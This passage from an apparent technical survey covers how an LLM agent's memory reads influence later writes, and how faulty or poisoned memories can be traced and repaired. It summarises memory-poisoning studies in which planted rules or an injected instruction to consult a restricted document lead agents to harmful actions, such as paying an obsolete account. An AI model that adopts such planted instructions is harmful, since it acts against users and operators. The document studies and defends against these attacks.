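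Paired runs with different memories give more direct evidence. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) uses them to find where a memory first changes an agent's action. Agents often adopted a conflicting memory at the first decision where they saw it, even when it was wrong for the task. Comparing only the final results is much less informative. In the MemUse experiment, an average run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a run without memory failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the run without memory solved. Two runs without memory differed by a similar amount, with each solving about 18 tasks that the other failed.

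Letting a judge pick the likely parents and then testing only those by removal would take less compute. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning kept 1.3 of about 25 candidates per decision, so if it were as selective on an agent's reads, the second stage would need about a twentieth of the removals. Removal would expose most of the edges based only on a shared topic, but it couldn't recover a read that the judge had dropped, so the judge should err towards keeping reads. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning is better for this despite its slightly lower F1, because it found 95% of the premises, compared with 85% without reasoning, and still kept only 1.6 candidates per decision.

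## Passive exposure and memory summaries: reads that look irrelevant yet change the write

Dropping reads that look irrelevant is sound only if those reads don't change the write. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into Context*, tested this by comparing models' choices with and without a passage shown just before the decision. They call reading the passage passive exposure, because nothing tells the model to agree with it.

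The main experiment used 24 everyday organisational choices, each between a more cautious and a less cautious action. In one, an arts centre with a new way of folding greeting cards can use it on all eighty sets or try it on ten first. Before the task, the model received one of two synthetic reports about industrial workshops. In the negative report, new procedures worked at first but failed after many repetitions, while in the positive one they kept working. Neither report mentioned the arts centre or greeting cards, and both ended with a caveat that the findings might not hold elsewhere.

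Zheng and colleagues collected 120 answers per model for each task and condition, across six prompt formats and both orders of the options. The table shows how often each model chose the less cautious action.

| Model | No report | After negative report | After positive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 27% | 66% |
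| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48% | 17% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |

These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. The negative report also mentions that failures cost less where organisations started small, which is weak evidence for trying ten sets first. A judge model might even rate the report as relevant.

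The product tasks are a cleaner test because each has a right answer. In one, a shopper wants the cheapest charger that delivers at least 65 watts and meets a few other requirements. Charger A qualifies at A$49, while Charger B costs A$44 but delivers only 60 watts. The reviews concern packaging, labels and customer service, none of which are requirements. Across 24 such tasks and the five open models, reviews that praised the wrong product or criticised the right one raised the probability of a wrong choice from 9% to 20%.

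Positive reviews of the wrong product made the models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and negative reviews made them 17 points more likely. Reviews of the right product had almost no effect. A judge that treated a negative review as a reason against a product would therefore get the direction of its influence wrong.

The models' acceptance of false claims about wind energy also rose from 14% to 28% after they read passages about other subjects. The passages were still related to the claims. For example, before the claim that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours, the models read about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox oil needed frequent replacement, which is a close analogy but not evidence about turbines. Acceptance of true statements stayed at about 89%, where it had little room to rise.

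All of these experiments are short and involve no retrieval or memory. In the decision and product tasks, the passage also came with the instruction "Read the following external document", which may have suggested that it mattered. Agents usually receive documents as tool results. When Zheng and colleagues delivered the workshop reports that way to the five open models, the positive report's effect fell from 10–30 points to 4–15 points. Four of the models still shifted in the same direction as the report, but the fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after reading about failures.

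### Reasoning that mentions the passage

An operator could try to find influential reads by searching the model's reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, the positive report's effect increased from 31 to 55 points. They examined 48 of the traces, and in every one the model used the report to support a recommendation. In 25 of them, it did so even after acknowledging that the evidence was limited. In one, the model described a report about proofreading as showing a correlation, not a rule, then used it to justify publishing after a single proofread.

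These statements show how the model justified a choice, but not what caused it. In one trace, the model wrongly assumed that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report. It gave this as a reason to check a document again, though it had also chosen to check again when it had no report. In another trace, the model recommended one option and then answered with the other. The 48 traces were not a random sample.

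A read can influence a model's choice even if the trace doesn't mention it. The models in the main experiment wrote no reasoning, and their choices still shifted. When a trace does mention a read, a better test of influence would be to delete the mention and have the model answer again from the edited trace.

### Hostility that survives summarization

An agent's memory often contains summaries of earlier exchanges, so a read can influence later writes even after its original wording is gone. Wang, Goyal and colleagues studied this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), using simulated discussions in which gpt-4o-mini agents replied in turn to a political Reddit post. They ran each discussion twice, instructing the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other, and kept the post, the later agents' instructions and the random seed the same.

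A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1. Let $\mu(G)$ be the average score in discussion $G$, leaving out the first agent's own messages. The paired effect for a post $s$ is

$$\Delta\mu(s) = \mu\big(G^{\text{hostile}}(s)\big) - \mu\big(G^{\text{neutral}}(s)\big).$$

When later agents could read the full transcript, the paired effect averaged 0.27 over 200 posts. In another version, each agent read only the previous message and a running summary of under 80 words, where an insult might be reduced to a remark that the discussion had grown heated. Every summary scored below 0.5, the threshold for toxic text, yet the effect was still 0.17. The summarizer was instructed to capture the tone of the discussion, so it isn't surprising that some hostility survived.

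To measure influence that a toxicity monitor would miss, Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap:

$$\text{SPG}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{hostile}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{neutral}\big].$$

Here $M_t$ is the summary, $v_{t+1}$ is the next message and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. Messages that followed a passing summary averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones, a gap of 0.140. They then tried cleaning the text at different points:

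| Cleaning | Paired effect | Sub-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite the finished summary if it is toxic | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Redact toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

They conclude that cleaning must come before summarization, because a summary that passes the detector won't be cleaned. This is sensible advice, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Cleaning messages before storing them also cleans the previous message, which the next agent reads in full. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary leaves that message unchanged, and a gap of 0.103 remained. The previous message may therefore account for much of the difference.

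Some of the figures also conflict. If every summary scored below 0.5, rewriting only those above 0.5 should have changed nothing, but the paired effect fell by 86%. For agents that read only the summary, the reported gap is 0.097 and the paired effect is 0.012, although the two should be close when every summary passes. Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of summaries scored below 0.03, which is incompatible with an average of 0.085 in the hostile runs. This makes it unclear how much a stricter detector would have caught. The gap also appeared in branching discussions, though it was smaller (0.049), so there is better evidence that the effect exists than for how large it is.

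Summarization can also weaken an influence. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, filled a memory store with answers that an evaluator had picked for their length, then measured how far a later agent's answers shifted. The shift was 84% smaller when a model summarized the memories than when they were merged without losing information. Two other models showed no shift, even without summarization. The study was small, with three seeds for most models and one for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

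### How a gate based on content would score these reads

Suppose Adler asks the bakery agent for 40 sacks of certified organic flour at the lowest price. Corvin's flour is certified and costs $21 a sack. Another mill, Dorn, charges $19 but has no certificate. The agent emails Adler that it has ordered the flour from Dorn and that the bakery needs payment in advance this time. Dorn is the wrong mill, and no bakery policy calls for advance payment.

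A judge model then scores how far the email draws on the content of each read. The scores and effects below are made up for illustration:

| Read | Judge's score | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Adler's request | 0.90 | The agent doesn't order flour |
| Price list with certificates | 0.85 | The agent asks the mills for prices |
| Note that Corvin raised its prices in May | 0.35 | None |
| Message about yeast stocks | 0.10 | None |
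| Review praising Dorn's printed sacks | 0.05 | The agent usually orders from Corvin |
| Summary mentioning a dispute with Adler over an invoice | 0.05 | The demand for advance payment usually disappears |

The summary came from a message in which another agent said Adler's staff were cheats. The harness summarized that message itself, so it can log the edge from the message to the summary. The gate must either keep or drop the edge from the summary to the email.

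With a threshold of 0.30, the gate keeps the top three reads, for a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 adds only the message about yeast, so precision falls to 2/4 and recall doesn't change. A threshold below 0.05 recovers the review and the summary but also keeps every other read, so the gate filters nothing. If the judge had scored the review at exactly zero, even MemLineage's lowest threshold would have dropped it.

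A more capable judge could make this worse. Printed sacks are not among Adler's requirements, so a careful judge would correctly conclude that the review shouldn't have affected the order. But the provenance graph needs to record what actually affected it. A crude text match might do better here, because the review and the email both name Dorn. It would probably fail on the workshop reports, which have almost nothing in common with the greeting-card task.

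Suppose that a share $q$ of true parents get scores that look just like those of irrelevant reads, and that the gate keeps a share $f$ of irrelevant reads. Even if it finds every other true parent,

$$\text{recall} \le (1-q) + qf.$$

If $q$ is 0.2 and the gate keeps 5% of irrelevant reads, recall can't exceed 0.81. Raising recall to 0.95 would require keeping 75% of the irrelevant reads. None of the experiments here measured $q$ for a working agent, and it probably depends heavily on what the agent reads.

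Calibration doesn't remove this limit if, as with Sightline, the labels come from judges that see only text.

### Small effects and unchanged facts

One reply is that these influences are usually too small to matter, or leave the facts in the write unchanged. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides evidence for and against this. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using ten fixed search results per question. Hagar varied only a short memory about the user and compared each answer with a matched answer given without it.

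A memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect on average, so adding unrelated text isn't always enough to change an answer. A memory that the user is a Republican shifted the cited sources politically to the right, equivalent to swapping one of the first three sources in about a fifth of answers. With a memory that the user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited one.

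A modest average effect can still account for most of the bad writes. In the product tasks, reviews raised wrong choices from 9.1% to 19.9%. If the reviews never prevented a wrong choice, the share of wrong choices that would not have happened without them is

$$\frac{0.199 - 0.091}{0.199} \approx 0.54.$$

So although the overall shift was only 11 points, a wrong choice made after reading the reviews was, on average, more likely than not caused by them. These wrong choices meet the definition of influence and belong in the blast radius if the reviews turn out to be faulty.

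When a read changes a write but leaves its facts intact, whether the influence matters depends on what the operator is trying to fix. If the summary had only made the email to Adler rude, someone checking for wrong orders could ignore the summary, but someone handling complaints could not. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a paper on robots, likewise treats a change in action as only the first step of an audit, then measures whether the robot completes its task.

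An operator can settle whether a write belongs in the blast radius by doing fresh runs with and without the suspect read and comparing only the parts of the write that matter, such as the mill, the price and the payment terms. A third set of runs, with neutral text in place of the read, helps separate the effect of the read's content from the effect of having extra text. By the cost rule from the Airlock discussion, a 54% chance that the reviews caused a wrong order justifies a check if missing the error would cost at least about twice as much as checking.

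In this case, correcting the read instead of removing it could hide its influence. If the praise for Dorn turns out to be fake, replacing it with honest criticism might leave the agent almost as likely to order from Dorn as it was before, as in the product tasks.

Small effects take many runs to detect. Averaged over all six models, the media-distrust memory raised citations of misinformation by 6.3 points, and even with 300 matched pairs the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 10.0. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), on training software agents, warns that averaging over runs generally can't remove a systematic shift in a replay, which could arise if a tool returns different results than it did originally.

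Testing every read this way would be impractical, but an operator can test a random sample of the edges that the gate dropped. If the gate dropped 1,000 edges and 3 of 100 sampled edges turned out to matter, then about 30 of the dropped edges probably matter, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 85.

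## Dependency-guided rollback repair: using the affected set to correct a run

Once the writes that a faulty record may have affected are known, they still have to be corrected. Deleting the record leaves its copies and consequences in place, and wiping the agent's memory also destroys everything sound. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dependency-guided rollback repair, which traces what a faulty memory may have affected, keeps anything supported by other evidence, and re-runs only the steps needed for a corrected answer. The faulty memory has to be identified by other means first.

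### One faulty summary, from graph to replay

In one test case, a customer asked a support agent for the status of an order and its refund window. The agent had stored a correct summary: the order had shipped and the refund window was 30 days. The experimenters changed the window to 45 days in a later update of that summary, and the agent repeated the wrong figure to the customer.

The repair software starts by building a graph of user messages, memories and steps. A step can be a memory lookup, a claim, a plan, a tool call, a tool result, an answer or a change to memory. The software doesn't infer edges from the text but copies them from identifiers in the log:

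| Edge | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| From evidence to the step that used it | Identifiers that the model lists as its evidence |
| From a step to a memory it wrote | Identifiers of the memories each step generated |
| From a memory to a step that updates, merges or deletes it | Identifiers of the memories each step invalidated |
| From a memory to one derived from it or replacing it | Lineage fields in the memory record |
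| From a user message to the first step of its turn | The log of the turn |
| From each step to the next | Order of execution |

The edges in the first row come from the writer model's own lists of evidence, which its prompts require with every claim, plan and answer. If the model relied on the 45-day summary without listing it, the graph would have no edge for that dependency.

Tracing starts from the step that wrote the faulty summary and follows every kind of edge except those that record execution order, so a step doesn't become suspect just by coming later. In this case it reached 21 items: five memories, four memory lookups, four claims, four answers, three memory writes and the update itself.

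The software then checks whether each claim, plan, answer, memory change and derived memory has support that the fault could not have reached. It cleared four memories derived from the summary but none of the later claims and answers. It also cleared the update that had introduced the 45 days, because that step had drawn on sound evidence. The check covers only what a step drew on, not whether its output agrees with that evidence, so a separate rule always re-runs the step that produced a faulty memory.

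Next, a planner deleted the faulty summary, marked the unsupported steps as invalid and selected for replay the ones that the final answer depended on. It left out one unsupported step and recorded that step as suspicious. Finally, the agent re-ran the selected steps in their original order without the invalid claims, so it couldn't cite them again. The new summary and the new answer both gave 30 days.

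### Support that doesn't come from the fault

A write can use a bad read and still be worth keeping. Suppose the bakery agent promised Adler the flour by Friday after reading the note about Corvin and the mill's booking page, which showed a truck with 40 available sacks arriving on Friday. The note is wrong about delivery times in general, but the promise is fine. A judge model or a text match could easily report an edge from the note to the promise, because the agent did use the note. Filtering out irrelevant reads would leave the promise in the affected set, since the note is relevant. The operator needs a second filter that checks whether the write is still justified without the faulty read.

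Let $F$ be the faulty memories, $A_0$ everything that tracing reached from them, and $E(v)$ the evidence listed for a step $v$. The rule is

$$\text{keep}(v) \iff \text{some } e \in E(v) \text{ is outside } F \cup A_0 \text{ and is not a user message}.$$

User messages don't count because they prompt a step without confirming its content. In the example, the booking page is outside both sets, so the software keeps the promise.

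Now suppose there was no booking page, and the agent's other evidence was a calendar entry saying "Corvin, Friday", which it had written from the note a week earlier. The two reads agree, but they aren't independent. Leave-one-out would score both at zero, as it does for any duplicates. Tracing the graph works better, because it reaches the calendar entry and puts it in $A_0$, where it can't support anything. An affected item that passes the check can't support other affected items either, because two memories derived from the same error could then help each other pass.

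In one of the travel cases, a record belonging to another user listed the airline of a confirmed flight as Qantas instead of ANA, and the agent's flight summary then listed Qantas too. When a judge model planned the repair, it fixed the answer but left the summary in memory, and the error came back. Rollback repair replaced the summary as well.

The rule is too lenient in another way, because one sound source is enough to keep a write, whatever part of the write that source supports. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that fixes a destination and a budget. The software keeps the plan even if the only sound source concerns the destination. In the bakery, a plan to offer Adler 40 sacks at the list price by Friday might cite the price list and the faulty note. The price list is sound, so the software keeps the plan, including the wrong date. The rule is therefore weaker than independent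 support as defined earlier, which requires the remaining evidence to lead to the same write.

The rule for derived memories is even looser. A derived memory passes if any chain of its sources leads back to a user message, an unaffected tool result or a sound original memory. Most things an agent stores probably trace back to something a user said, and 141 of the 143 derived memories the software checked passed.

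### What the repair recovered

The benchmark has 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults are false values, outdated records that should have been deleted, records from another user, and summaries that changed the content they summarized. Every fault changed the final answer and at least one other thing. All methods used GPT-4o, started with the faulty memories already identified, and ran once.

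A case counts as recovered if the new answer contains every expected fact and none of the false ones. Wang and colleagues then gave the repaired memory to a fresh agent, asked the last question again, and counted how many of the recovered cases failed this time. The "Recovered and stayed correct" column combines these two figures and is approximate, because they left out repeats they couldn't score.

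| Method | Recovered | Failed again | Recovered and stayed correct | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Judge model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Replay from the likeliest root cause | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the affected memories that the agent used | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
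| Score memories and delete suspicious ones | 32.0% | 29.2% | 23% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Rollback without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 65% | 98.6% | 6.5 |
| Rollback without the planner | 71.3% | 43.0% | 41% | 99.6% | 9.2 |
| Rollback, but replay almost every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Rollback repair recovered the most answers of any complete method, but the judge's repairs lasted better. Repairs made by replaying almost everything lasted best, but took about four times as many calls. Most of the repeat failures involved outdated records. Rollback repair recovered 94% of the cases with outdated records, but 78% of those failed again, possibly because the first repair could use the log of the original session, while the fresh agent had only the memory store, which may still have lacked the new value.

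Rollback repair had a perfect score for keeping sound memories, but across the 150 cases it deactivated no memories except those already known to be faulty. Even an unsupported memory stays active unless it repeats a detail, such as a number or date, that appears in a faulty memory and in no sound one.

The graph was also worse than the judge at identifying which claims the fault had affected. Its F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the judge and 0.85 for the method that replays from the root cause. A repair can therefore produce the right answer from an inaccurate blast radius, partly because it always regenerates the final answer. F1 matters more to an operator who wants a list of affected writes. But the judge's advantage depended on the model. Its F1 fell to 0.60 with Gemini-3.6-Flash and 0.74 with Qwen3.6-27B, while the graph's didn't change because its tracing makes no model calls.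 The two methods recovered similar numbers of cases with these models: rollback recovered 73% with Gemini and 66% with Qwen, and the judge recovered 74% and 61%.

Removing the support check raised recovery from 128 cases to 132. A difference of four cases in a single run could be chance, but the check can be expected to prevent some recoveries because it keeps a plan when half of it has a sound source. The check saved about 0.8 calls per case, or 30 calls for each of those four recoveries, which is a poor trade if a failed repair means a wrong payment.

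The check was still fairly selective. Removing it lowered the graph's F1 for affected claims from 0.57 to 0.51. Its removal only adds claims to the invalid set, namely those it had cleared, so a drop of that size means fewer than about a quarter of them were truly affected. The wrongly cleared claims may have mattered more than the sound ones, however.

Wang and colleagues also adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long agent histories, and put several false memories in most of them. Rollback repair recovered 68% of the cases, replaying from the root cause recovered 54%, and the judge recovered 26%. In one case, three memories at different levels of summary contained the same wrong name for a button. The judge deleted all three, but its replay produced the wrong name again.

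### Tracing is easy once the edges are known

The system in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of which claims in a conversation rest on which others. When someone withdraws a premise, the system follows the graph's edges to every claim that depended on it, directly or through other claims. The paper tested this tracing separately from finding the edges.

The test used 16 long case files from RECON, a memory benchmark that already specifies which steps require which earlier results. In each of 64 scenarios, one step was withdrawn and the task was to identify which others would lose their support. Following the dependency edges to the end found all 198 dependents with no false positives. Stopping after one edge gave the right set in only 13 scenarios.

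GPT-4o did almost as well. It was right in all 64 scenarios when given only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens. It was right in 61 when given the whole case file's structure, about 51,000 tokens, and named one extra step in each of the other three, for a precision of 0.985 and a recall of 1.

The perfect score for graph traversal does not measure whether the edges are right. He and colleagues confirmed that in all 64 scenarios the benchmark's correct answers are the steps reachable through its own edges, so any correct traversal must score 100%. Traversal is fast, though, taking under a microsecond per query in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

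The results were more varied when a model had to work out the graph from raw text. On one benchmark, GPT-4o recorded 4,355 of 4,361 edits that removed a premise supporting a conclusion. On another, it read a stream of numbered facts, some of which replaced earlier ones, and its graph overlapped almost completely with the correct one (1.000 for 6,000 tokens and 0.989 for 32,000). But these texts make the changes easy to spot. For example, India's capital is New Delhi in one fact and Grosseto in a later one. Noticing that the second fact replaces the first is much easier than noticing that an order to S-114 depends on a note about delivery times.

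A staged 13-turn conversation between three engineers investigating an outage was harder. The models had to label what each turn did, such as propose, weaken or abandon an explanation. Even with full definitions and a summary of the graph so far, Claude Sonnet 4 got every label right in 63% of turns and GPT-4o in 52%. On the four turns where the engineers' view of the problem changed most, the figures were 30% and 50%. The test was small, and newer models may do better. But if a model misses the turn where someone abandons an explanation, the graph will still include that explanation as if it held, and even a perfect traversal will then give the wrong answer.

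He and colleagues also use the opposite rule for support. Their system accepts a claim only if everything it rests on still stands, while rollback repair needs just one sound source. Each rule gets a different version of the Friday promise wrong:

| Evidence for the promise | Correct decision | One sound source is enough | Every source must stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty note and the mill's booking page | Keep | Keep | Flag |
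| Faulty note and price list | Flag | Keep | Flag |
| Faulty note and a calendar entry copied from it | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Both rules use a plain list of sources, which doesn't show whether the agent needed all of them or any one of them. It would be better to record sets of reads that are each enough to justify the write. If $\mathcal{J}(v)$ is the collection of these sets for a write $v$, the rule becomes

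$$\text{keep}(v) \iff \text{some } J \in \mathcal{J}(v) \text{ has no member in } F \cup A_0.$$

Truth-maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that revise their beliefs when a premise fails, store reasons in this form. An agent's log doesn't, but the search used in permissive label propagation looks for the smallest such sets by removing reads. An operator who already knows the affected set can use less computation by removing all of it from the context at once and testing whether the agent would still make the write. This should give the correct decision in all three rows if tracing has found every copy of the error.

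### When re-running a step can restore the right answer

Replay can correct a write only if the agent can still get the right information. In one shopping case, a false memory listed a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a more expensive store. Rollback repair reran the price comparison tool, which returned the correct price, and the agent changed its recommendation. None of the other methods recovered this case. If the agent had had no such tool and the false memory had been its only record of the price, deleting the memory would have left it with no price for that store to compare.

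Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how much this matters. Re-derivability is how much of what a step needs it can rebuild from the original problem. They split 120 difficult arithmetic problems into four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing it and formatting the answer. Each stage normally saw only the message from the one before it. They put a wrong value in the first stage's message, then also gave the original problem to some or all of the later stages. The table shows how many problems the pipeline solved:

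| Model | No fault, messages only | Fault, messages only | Fault, problem given to all later stages | No fault, problem given to all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 21% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 20% | 58% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 19% | 58% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 13% | 37% | 38% |

The result is clearest for Phi-4. Without a fault, seeing the problem again made almost no difference to it, so its rise from 19% to 58% with the fault is recovery from the error. Qwen3-14B improved by 30 points even without a fault, so much of its gain may come from fixing a weakness in the pipeline. Llama did so badly without the problem that the fault had no detectable effect on it.

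The extra text helped because of the information it contained. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B kept 22% of its fault-free accuracy, compared with 69% when all the words were visible. Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the very next stage, which raised the share of accuracy kept from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens per problem.

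Giving later stages a longer history does not replace giving them the problem. When they already had the problem, also showing them all the earlier messages made no detectable difference on three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. This is expected, because those messages contain the fault or follow from it. Reviewing agents also needed the problem, and their solve rate was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with it than without it. On the two Qwen models, a reviewer without the problem did not change the result of any item. In pipelines with no fault, such a reviewer lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

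Even with the problem visible, the first three models did much worse with the fault than without it. The wrong message was still in the prompt, and replacing it with an uninformative line raised Phi-4's accuracy by another 21 points. The same replacement had no detectable effect on the two Qwen models. Rollback repair withholds invalid claims during replay, so it should help in cases like Phi-4's.

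Starting over can also be better than repairing. Calling Qwen3-14B once on each original problem, without the pipeline, solved 83% of them, while the faulty pipeline solved at most 60%. If an agent's task is short and its sources are still available, an operator should probably rerun the whole task instead of patching it.

For an agent's long-term memory, starting over takes more work. *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) compares starting over with a targeted repair after an attacker's instructions have entered the memory. The targeted repair deactivates every stored item descended from those instructions, then re-runs only the steps that wrote those items, using clean inputs. If clean inputs aren't available, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after that point.

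Uyar shows that the repaired memory is independent of the attack under four conditions. All influence between sessions must pass through stored items, the log must record every parent, the list of suspicious sources must include all the bad ones, and a re-run with the same inputs must give the same output. The second condition is the hardest for a relevance gate to meet, since wrongly dropping a single edge violates it. The fourth is unrealistic for hosted models, although a re-run whose output varies can still be clean if its inputs contain nothing from the attack.

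In a scripted test with eight tasks, the targeted method and the full rollback both stopped the attack. After either one, the agent correctly answered 75% of later questions about sound facts. When the agent's memory consisted of separate entries, the targeted method took 9 model calls and the rollback took 17. Making no repair took 8 calls, presumably for the later sessions, so the targeted repair added about one. Deactivating the descendants without re-running anything also stopped the attack, but the agent then answered none of the questions about sound facts. The descendants of a bad read can include good information, so an operator who removes all of them loses that information too.

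When the agent kept one running summary, the targeted method fell back to the full rollback every time and saved nothing. This is probably because each summary includes the one before it, so there was no clean version to build on after the attack. Separate entries are easier to trace and repair because each one doesn't include the entry before it.

Uyar repeated the comparison with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two of the tasks. In one, the agent read a file with an instruction to consult a restricted document whenever someone asked about travel expenses. It saved this instruction as a note, along with a legitimate fact about a contractor's allowance. Without repair, the agent went back to the restricted document. The targeted method deactivated four items and re-ran two writes, after which the agent used the public policy and still had the allowance fact. The method succeeded in all six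 runs across the two tasks, while the attack persisted in all six runs without repair. Uyar had expected the clearest results on these two tasks, and live runs with running summaries were less stable.

Neither repair method can undo what has already happened outside the agent. Wang and colleagues only allow a tool that acts on the world to be replayed if the operator can reset the action or compensate for it. The bakery can correct its note, its calendar and its plans, but Adler already has the email promising flour by Friday, so the agent has to send a correction.

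## How attribution differs between model families

An operator who has tuned a relevance gate for an agent built on Qwen may later rebuild the agent on Claude, or replace only the judge model. A new writer model may rely on different reads, which changes the true edges (a writer effect). A new judge model may attribute the same write to different reads, which changes only the reported edges (a judge effect).

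A test that uses one model to both write and judge, then swaps it for another, can't separate differences in writing from differences in judging. Suppose models A and B each write 100 emails with the note about Corvin in context. A relies on the note in 60 emails and B in 30. As a judge, A finds 70% of the emails that relied on the note and wrongly flags 10% of the others, while B finds 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

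| Writer | Judge | Emails flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 46 | 42 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| B | B | 48 | 27 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| A | B | 66 | 54 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B | A | 28 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A uses the note twice as often as the other model, but running only the first two rows would give 46 and 48 flags, suggesting that the models use it about equally.

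Precision also depends on the writer when the judge stays the same. If the writer relies on a share $p$ of the reads it receives, a judge with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Judge A's precision falls from 0.91 to 0.75 only because writer B relies on the note less often. In practice $r$ and $f$ probably vary with the writer too, since a judge can trace a copied sentence more easily than a paraphrase.

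No published study appears to give writers from several families the same reads, keep the gate fixed, and measure precision and recall against true dependents established separately for each writer. NeuroTaint's test with two writer models is the most direct evidence, but its labels recorded what was supposed to happen in each scenario, so its lower recall with claude-opus-4-6 does not necessarily mean that it missed more flows.

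Judge effects are easier to isolate, because several judges can read the same log. In the rollback-repair experiment, the judge's F1 for finding affected claims ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 across three models, presumably on the same runs. In premise recovery, 22% to 32% of the premises that the Gemma, GLM and Qwen models named were wrong. These differences are large, but the models also differ in size and age, so model family may not be the cause.

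### Twenty-four versions of one agent

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the same 310 memory attacks on 24 versions of an agent, one for each combination of three models, two harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes) and four memory systems. The memory systems were Native, which uses the harness's own memory files; Mem0, which stores text records; Mem0-Graph, which also links records that mention the same things; and A-MEM, which stores notes with keywords and tags.

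In the paper's opening example, a supplier's PDF gives payment details that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves them as a standing preference without the date. When a user asks it to process an invoice in July, it pays an obsolete account. In each test case, the agent likewise meets a malicious rule during an ordinary task, then gets a harmless request in a later session. Starting from a separate copy of the poisoned memory, the agent also gets a neutral request to clean up, which doesn't name the malicious rule.

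On average, the rule persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, adopted it in 53.7%, and completed the chain to the specified harm in 50.3%. If adoption counts as influence, a graph that treated every recalled rule as used would have a precision of about 0.71.

Chen and colleagues report adoption on its own only as an average. For each version of the agent, they report how often a stored rule led to recall, adoption and harm:

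| Model | Harness | Native | Mem0 | Mem0-Graph | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 61% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes | 70% | 64% | 61% | 59% |
| MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw | 54% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Hermes | 59% | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 74% | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hermes | 73% | 65% | 62% | 54% |

MiniMax-M3 has the lowest rate in all eight combinations of harness and memory system. It averages 53%, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 65% for GPT-5.5. Each case ran only once per version, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent order. A graph that linked every stored rule to the later task would therefore be more precise for GPT-5.5 than for MiniMax-M3, even with identical edges.

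This still doesn't isolate the writer's effect, because the models didn't have identical reads. Each model saved the rule in its own way, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended up with 95% of the rules in memory while MiniMax-M3 ended up with 76%. The rates in the table cover only the rules that each model stored. A gap between two models could come from what they saved, what they later retrieved, or how they used what they retrieved, and only the last is an effect of the writer. The rates also don't subtract how often the agent would have caused the same harm without the rule.

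DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged every run, including its own. Two people each labelled the same 500 records and agreed with it on 90.6% and 91.8% of them. This agreement is good, but Chen and colleagues don't break it down by writer. Using the same judge throughout avoids the confusion in the first table only if that judge makes the same errors for every writer. GPT-5.5 also drafted the cases, which may have made the planted rules more natural for it to follow.

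### Repairs that delete too much

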